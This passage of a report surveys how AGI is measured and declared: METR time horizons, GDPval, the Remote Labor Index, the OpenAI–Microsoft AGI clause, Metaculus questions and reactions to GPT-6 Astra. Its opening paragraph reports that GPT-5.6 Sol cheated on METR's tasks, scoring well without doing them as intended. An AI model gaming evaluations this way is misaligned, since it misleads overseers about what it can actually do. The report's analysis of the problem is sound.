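A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was even harder to measure because the model cheated. METR checks for runs in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, and it has to decide whether to count them as failures, count them as successes or exclude them. Depending on that choice, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that range covers about a year and a half of progress. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and forecast that the horizon would reach one working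 month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Sol's highest figure would beat that forecast by two years, but this is a better reason to doubt the figure than to bring the forecast forward.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models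 remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

### How much is an hour?

Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This also makes 80 per cent horizons in that range unstable, because a small change in reliability can change them greatly.

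The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't yet know the project.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that models were improving at a similar rate on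 both halves. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't show what a model can do today.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is messier still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those taking four to eight. The rate also varied a lot with the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those in writing code to run models for users.

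METR's formula can turn the October figures into a rough time horizon. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the 50 per cent horizon is about 2 hours 20 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is about 17 minutes. This is close to GPT-5's result on METR's tasks in August 2025.

Naam reaches a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's chart using ECI scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

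Much of this gap may come from measuring task length in different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well, a contractor might need 5 to 18 times as long, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to between two- and sevenfold. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and a fixed difference between insiders and contractors can't explain that. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. Still, Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that useful work grows at the rate METR measures.

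### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good.

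In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied the most comparisons, at 47.6 per cent, while GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 per cent. OpenAI built the test, so the top score going to a rival's model is some reassurance. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4.

A score of 83 per cent means that graders usually liked the model's work at least as much as a professional's, not that the model can do 83 per cent of an occupation. If the model's work and the professional's were equally good and graders always had to pick a winner, the model would score 50 per cent.

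The Remote Labor Index, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, followed a month later. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, most of them from people working through Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans, small video games and interactive data displays. The freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5, and the average project cost about $630. The model gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

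The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent), and GPT-5 completed four. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, completed nine (3.75 per cent). Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240 completed freelance projects |
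| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, games, data displays |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Evaluators standing in for a client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) |

GPT-5 scored more than twenty times as high on GDPval as on the other test. Progress between models can't explain the gap, because the same model took both tests. The pass marks don't explain much of it either, since the standard on both is work at least as good as a professional's.

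The main difference is the kind of work. A language model can write a report or fill in a spreadsheet directly, whereas an animation or a floor plan requires using specialised software and looking closely at the result. Many failures in the Remote Labor Index were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or videos that stopped far too early. The projects were also longer, which gave the agents more chances to go wrong.

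GDPval's tasks also come with fuller instructions than most people get at work. The task writers explained what they wanted and attached the right files. When OpenAI removed some of that context, GPT-5 did worse.

Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of the economy. OpenAI chose occupations partly for their total wages, a sensible measure of economic value, but left out work that is mainly physical. Mazeika and colleagues used work that freelancers sell online, which overrepresents design and media, and excluded projects that required talking with the client. The high scores on GDPval and the low scores on the Remote Labor Index therefore don't show how much of all paid work AI can do.

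OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra. The test is internal, so outsiders cannot verify the result.

### Do these tests measure generality?

METR expects AI time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data for many of them. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A single horizon for AI would therefore be an average over fields, and someone would have to decide how much each field counts, as with a composite index.

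GDPval is much broader, and its coverage of 44 occupations is decent evidence of range. But each task is separate and ends when the model submits its work. A new employee also starts out knowing nothing about the firm, but after six months she has learned which client dislikes surprises and which spreadsheet has errors. None of these three tests measures whether a model gets better at a job by doing it, although that ability is central to many accounts of general intelligence.

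Passing the tests is also a long way from replacing a worker. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. A lawyer writes briefs, but also has to find out what the client really wants and take responsibility when a brief is wrong. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy based on METR's chart, which doesn't measure how many jobs AI can take over.

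Todd suggests testing the charter's definition more directly by asking whether employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Writing before GPT-6 Astra, he thought AI clearly did not pass this test. Aguilera Briones concludes that we can't tell whether AI meets an economic definition of AGI without evidence that it is actually replacing labour. Hiring decisions or a company's profits would be such evidence, and at least one contract has used profits as a threshold. But both depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on what the AI can do.

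Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. None of the models met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. One research institute is a very small part of the economy, but the result suggests that a model can get a record index score and still be unable to do an ordinary office job.

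Defenders of these measures can answer that hours and fees at least mean something outside the test. A manager knows what a day of a programmer's time costs and can try the same kind of task on her own staff, which she can't do with an ECI point. Other people can also use these units to show that a measure is wrong. Naam could compare METR's chart with OpenAI's records only because both use human working time, and the comparison revealed a gap that no exam score would have shown. But working time is less exact than it looks, since a task that takes a contractor an hour can take the person who wrote the code ten minutes.

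## AGI as a condition in a contract and in forecasting questions

Working hours and fees measure progress by degrees, but a contract or a bet needs a yes-or-no answer from somebody with the authority to give it. From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors, gave Microsoft rights that were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Since 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting when AGI will arrive, and the site needs a way to tell when it has.

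### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under this arrangement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's only public definition of AGI, in its charter, was based on economically valuable work and included no way to check whether it had been met.

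OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable, because announcing AGI could have freed OpenAI from a large obligation. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, since its rights would end once AGI existed. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a definition may be sound, but outsiders have good reason to doubt it.

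### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had a much more concrete definition. Its report, which Willison quotes, drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement, so the figure comes from press reports.

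The threshold matched the cap OpenAI had at the time on its early investors' returns. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay investors everything it owed them. This is a sensible commercial term, but an odd definition of AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

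Profit is an attractive criterion because accountants can check it without agreeing on what reasoning is. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, and whether a system could earn $100 billion in future is a forecast that accounts can't settle. The reported wording also sets a total with no time limit. If past profits counted, a company making $10 billion a year in profit from one product would reach the threshold in ten years without improving the product.

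Profit doesn't measure generality either. A system that only chose which advertisements to show could earn $100 billion, while one that could do any office job might earn very little if several rivals sold an equally good system at close to cost. The charter's definition is also economic, but it at least requires a range of abilities, since it covers "most" valuable work.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

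The two companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power.

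The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, in an announcement that Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, both published:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its Azure cloud service | Until AGI | None |
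| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, the panel verifies | Not mentioned |

A panel was a better judge than OpenAI alone, but the October announcement didn't specify who would sit on it, who would choose them or what definition they would apply. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the company and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the October terms still held. According to Willison's quotation from it, the "contractual definition of AGI" was also unchanged. So a definition existed, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion.

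According to the April announcement, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, puts the payments at 20 per cent of revenue and calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the AGI clause. Willison concludes that, as far as he can tell, the clause is no longer in force. This is an inference, because Microsoft's statement doesn't mention AGI. The inference is strong for the payments and the exclusive rights, which no longer depend on any milestone, but weaker for the research methods, because the announcement doesn't specify whether a finding of AGI before 2030 would still end Microsoft's rights to them.

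A contract can replace a definition of AGI with a date, which is much easier to enforce. Forecasters can't do this, because the date is what they are trying to predict.

### Two bundles of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the older of the two main Metaculus questions. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called its target simply "an artificial general intelligence", and the site later changed this to "weakly general AI". A second question asks about the first "general AI system" and sets harder tests, whose wording Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. In each case, a single system has to pass all four tests:

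| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | Mean accuracy of at least 90% across all tasks in MMLU |
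| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% strict accuracy, with one answer per problem, on the interview-level problems of the APPS programming benchmark |
| Game or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
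| People who can do all this | A typical college-educated person, "easily" | At least some people |

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win silver, a program had to convince judges that the human was the machine. Winograd questions test whether a system understands what a pronoun refers to, for example by asking what was too wide in "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too wide". The SAT is an American university entrance exam. Three-quarters of the students who sit it score below the 75th percentile, so "easily" overstates what the typical graduate can do.

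The system must also be "unified", which rules out combining four specialised programs. For the first question, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or identify objects in the game while playing, for example. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a forum post, points out that a developer could take one model, such as GPT-5, and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and the game. This would produce a single system that could explain itself, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. I think this objection is right, because anyone who knows the tests in advance can train a system to have the skills they require, as Chollet warned.

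Either question is settled when someone demonstrates a system that passes the tests, or when the developers of a system make a "confident credible statement" that it can pass them. If people disagree about the first question, its author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question on the forecasting site Manifold, has the same kind of three-person committee. General remarks about AGI, such as those OpenAI's president Greg Brockman made in September 2026, don't settle either question, because the developers' statement has to be about these particular tests.

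Questions about what a company will say are much easier to settle. Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no.

### What current systems have passed

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by the AI commentator Ethan Mollick that models had passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd questions and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. This was not an official ruling, and Mollick named three different models, while the question requires a single model to pass all four tests.

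The Turing test is the main point of dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the machine fail. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted it as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5 succeeded in Jones and Bergen's study, but the conversations lasted five minutes and the participants were not specialists in exposing chatbots. Nobody can settle the dispute by entering a model for the Loebner Prize, because the contest last took place in 2019.

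Mollick's claim about GPT-3 seems wrong under the forecasting question's criteria. GPT-3 scored about 78 per cent on Winogrande, the more robust version of the Winograd test, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent, both below the required 90. Current models would very probably pass, but developers have largely stopped reporting scores on this test. Its questions have been public for years, so a high score now would be poor evidence of understanding.

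GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, well above the SAT threshold of 600, which marked the 75th percentile in 2016. The condition about training data is harder to meet, because data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. A strict reading may therefore rule out all the leading models, though outsiders can't check how many exams their training data included.

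The Atari test comes closest to measuring how efficiently a system learns. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might pass, though those games are turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. Montezuma's Revenge is also famous and has many published guides, so a model might not need to learn much. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025 its median forecast was 29 April 2026.

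OpenAI's o1 passed the harder question's MMLU threshold in 2024, scoring about 92 per cent. An audit that year estimated that about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contained errors, so the benchmark had little left to measure. Developers rarely report APPS scores any more, but current models do well on harder programming tests and could probably pass the APPS threshold if the benchmark's answer checks are sound.

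That leaves the two-hour Turing test and the model car, and nobody seems to have publicly attempted either in the required form. Assembling the car takes physical skill, which Google DeepMind's framework and the AGI Score both leave out. A system could match people at every mental task, and the question would still not resolve until a robot could handle small screws. Forecasts for this question therefore depend largely on expectations about robotics and about whether anyone will organise the demonstrations.

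### What the forecasts say

The median forecasts on Metaculus have moved a lot in a year:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July and October 2026, the first median moved about a year closer and the second about two years. GPT-6 Astra came out in that period, which may explain some of the change.

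On 26 October 2026, the range given with the site's median forecast for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026. These ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, so forecasters gave roughly a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed. This makes sense because an existing model could still qualify. The answer is the date on which developers first publicly described the system, even if the ruling comes much later. Some forecasters may also not have updated their old forecasts.

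The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates. Its panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, consists of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert predicted AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question is settled when most panellists agree that AGI exists, a method similar to the opinion poll that Turing considered an absurd way to decide whether machines can think.

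The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers, but it means the headline dates understate the gap with Metaculus, whose questions have no such condition.

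Predictions of what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. In an earlier survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But someone who expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" may be quite sure that progress will not be rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the error.

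### Definition or forecaster?

The survey took place in spring, so the fairest comparison is with a Metaculus forecast from about the same time. According to Longterm Wiki, the median forecast in March 2026 for the first general AI system was September 2032. That is about 18 years before the experts' date.

The definitions probably explain most of this. Passing four fixed tests, two of which are already easy, is much less demanding than beating excellent lawyers, accountants and engineers at everything their jobs involve. Forecasts on the same site also vary widely with the target. In 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was August 2033 for the first general AI system and February 2044 for "transformative AI", which usually means AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and only 164 the second, so differences in who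 took part could explain some of the gap.

Wording can affect forecasts even when two questions seem to ask nearly the same thing. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference is almost entirely due to the wording.

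By comparison, the experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel gave medians only three years apart on the same question. This suggests that the definition matters more than the choice of forecasters, but it doesn't rule out a large difference between the panel and Metaculus users. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and it may attract people who expect fast progress. Someone would have to ask the panel and Metaculus users the same question to separate the two effects.

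Some evidence suggests that the panel is too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but they don't justify moving the forecast from 2050 to 2030. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right about how long it will take AI to outperform skilled professionals in every office job.

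## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered the question of whether AGI existed. OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to address it, because the latest revision of its agreement with Microsoft had apparently removed the question.

### What Brockman said

Briefing reporters on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and, when asked whether it could mark the arrival of AGI, replied "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also made clear that this was his own view: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*).

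When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Brockman, answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI published scores and Brockman said what he believed they meant, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

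The wording matters because "Astra is AGI" and "we are in the AGI era" are different kinds of statement. A Chinese commentary, 吴 (2026), *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, notes that anyone who makes the first claim must provide a definition and test results, while the second leaves plenty of room for interpretation. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, in the Swiss newspaper Blick, remarks more bluntly that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it.

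Brockman's reason for his belief, as Blick reports it, was that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same interfaces that people use. Both parts of this argument have some support. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped to prove a bound of 186. In a demonstration video, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it looked for food and booked a tennis court.

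Earlier in 2026, Brockman had described AGI in a way that is easier to check. R&D World quotes him as expecting a system that would still be "jagged" but could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. He thought OpenAI was then 70 to 80 per cent of the way there.

OpenAI's own launch figures fit this description badly. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step office workflow, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. That is much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 per cent, but hard to reconcile with "almost any". On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, Astra scored 59.3 per cent. OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison, so neither result shows that Astra is worse than an office worker.

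### Disagreement inside OpenAI

On a podcast shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was sort of here (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

Another Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), reports two more statements from the same ten days or so. Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI.

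Three senior people at one company had the same access to Astra and gave three different answers. They can't have disagreed much about its scores, so the likeliest explanation is that they had no common test. Brockman more or less admitted this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with an operational one, and he agreed when the interviewer remarked that the meaning of AGI sounded unsettled too.

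### Huang's announcement

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." In the rest of the post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he congratulated OpenAI, said that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and promised that another 400,000 would soon come online.

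Huang benefits if people believe that more processors lead to AGI. Nvidia also signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, though 吴 notes that this was not a final agreement. These interests don't make his statement false. The bigger problem is that he gave no criterion for it, and his earlier criteria are inconsistent with one another.

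In 2024 Huang said that AI might reach AGI within five years if the term meant passing nearly every exam designed for people. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, in which case Astra can't have brought it about in September. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he dismissed the term as effectively meaningless shortly before the September post.

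### The case that AGI came earlier

Some researchers with no particular stake in Astra think AGI arrived years before it. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that although a language model trains on the narrow task of predicting the next word, doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

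Human brains seem to separate language from reasoning. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly. This is fair, because a machine needn't be organised like a brain, but it leaves open how well the models reason. Agüera y Arcas would say that is a separate question, because he considers the range of tasks a model can do, not its skill at them.

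The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, went further in a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that current language models have general intelligence at the human level. Their main argument is that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. We credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of what they say and do, without requiring them to be perfect, know every field or match the best human in any of them. Chen and his colleagues point to models that pass for human in conversation, win medals in mathematics competitions and help with research, and they don't think it matters that the models learn less efficiently than people.

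Chen and colleagues are right that critics often demand more of a machine than any person could deliver. But we accept thin evidence about a stranger because we know a lot about people in general. A stranger who can explain a proof can almost certainly remember tomorrow what we told her today, but a model that explains the same proof may not, so the same conversation is weaker evidence about the model. To settle the matter, Chen and colleagues would need evidence that a model with the abilities they list also has the ordinary ones that nobody bothers to test in adults.

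### What the sceptics would accept

**Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He reasons that the human mind is the only example of general intelligence we know of, so a system that lacks some of its abilities isn't general. In interviews he has named learning from experience, long-term planning, creativity and consistency as the main gaps in current systems.

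Hassabis has also said what would persuade him that AGI had arrived. In 2025 he suggested checking for human breadth by testing a system on many thousands of cognitive tasks, then giving several hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. In 2026 he proposed a much harder test, in which a system that knew only the science of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human in history would pass that test. Hassabis leads one of OpenAI's main rivals, so a strict standard suits him while a competitor is claiming success, but he held these views well before Astra.

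Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks AGI has picked up too many vague meanings. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as summarised by 吴, describes a system that would match or exceed top experts in most important fields, work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies that work much faster than people. He expects it around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Huxiu.

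Evidence for this would have to come from long, independent work at an expert's level. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, an early user of Astra, said it could work on a single job for several days. His statement is evidence of how long Astra can work, but not of whether a top expert would have done the work better. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells a competing model, and his description concerns the effects that the company says it worries about most.

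Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such task would confirm his prediction, but disproving it would be harder because a search that found nothing could always continue. He regards ARC-AGI-3 as a test of one part of intelligence, adapting efficiently to something new, and doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

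**Gary Marcus** set out his reasons before Astra existed, and R&D World reports three of them. He argued that scaling up models is a trend that can fade, that models make mistakes when a task differs from their training data, and that general intelligence may be the wrong goal. The third reason rests on his view that the best AI system yet built is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts molecular structures. Astra's success with games that were new to it is some evidence against the second. Marcus's examples, such as models that can't label the parts of an elephant, may well be out of date.

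In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tests, of which an AI would have to pass at least three by the end of 2029. The tests were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus, a scientist who sold an AI company to Uber, is also a professional critic of language models, so his reputation is at stake. But his tests are more specific than anything Brockman or Huang has offered.

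ARC Prize, on whose benchmark Astra earned its most famous score, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation exists to measure the gap between AI and people, so it would lose much of its purpose if the gap closed. It still praised Astra, calling it a step-function change.

### The definitions applied to Astra

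The table below applies the definitions from earlier in the report to GPT-6 Astra. "Not measured" means no published result establishes whether the model meets the definition.

| Definition or threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast (1950) | Not measured | The best-known pass was by GPT-4.5, not Astra |
| Gubrud (1997): replacing human minds in industrial and military operations | Not measured | The launch tests cover very few such operations |
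| Goertzel and Pennachin's book (2007) | Not measured | Astra learned new games, but the book set no test of self-understanding |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Not measured | No published result compares Astra with people at most valuable work |
| OpenAI's later wording: "generally smarter than humans" | Not measured | The wording names no tasks and no comparison group |
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Met | He says that much weaker models already qualified |
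| Bach: learning better than people from less text | Not met | He says present systems still need vastly more |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not measured | The results cover 55 games |
| ARC Prize: solving ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness | Not met | Astra scored 62.7% |
| DeepMind Level 1, Emerging AGI | Met | DeepMind put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 |
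| DeepMind Level 2, Competent AGI | Not measured | The level has no benchmark |
| DeepMind's profile: above the median on all ten faculties | Not measured | The framework's published profiles are hypothetical |
| AGI Score of 100% | Not measured | The official results stop at GPT-5 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: ability to earn about $100 billion | Not measured | The reported wording requires a forecast of profits |
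| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not measured | No single system has publicly taken all four tests |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Not measured | No public attempt at the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beating top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Not measured | No published test covers every occupation |

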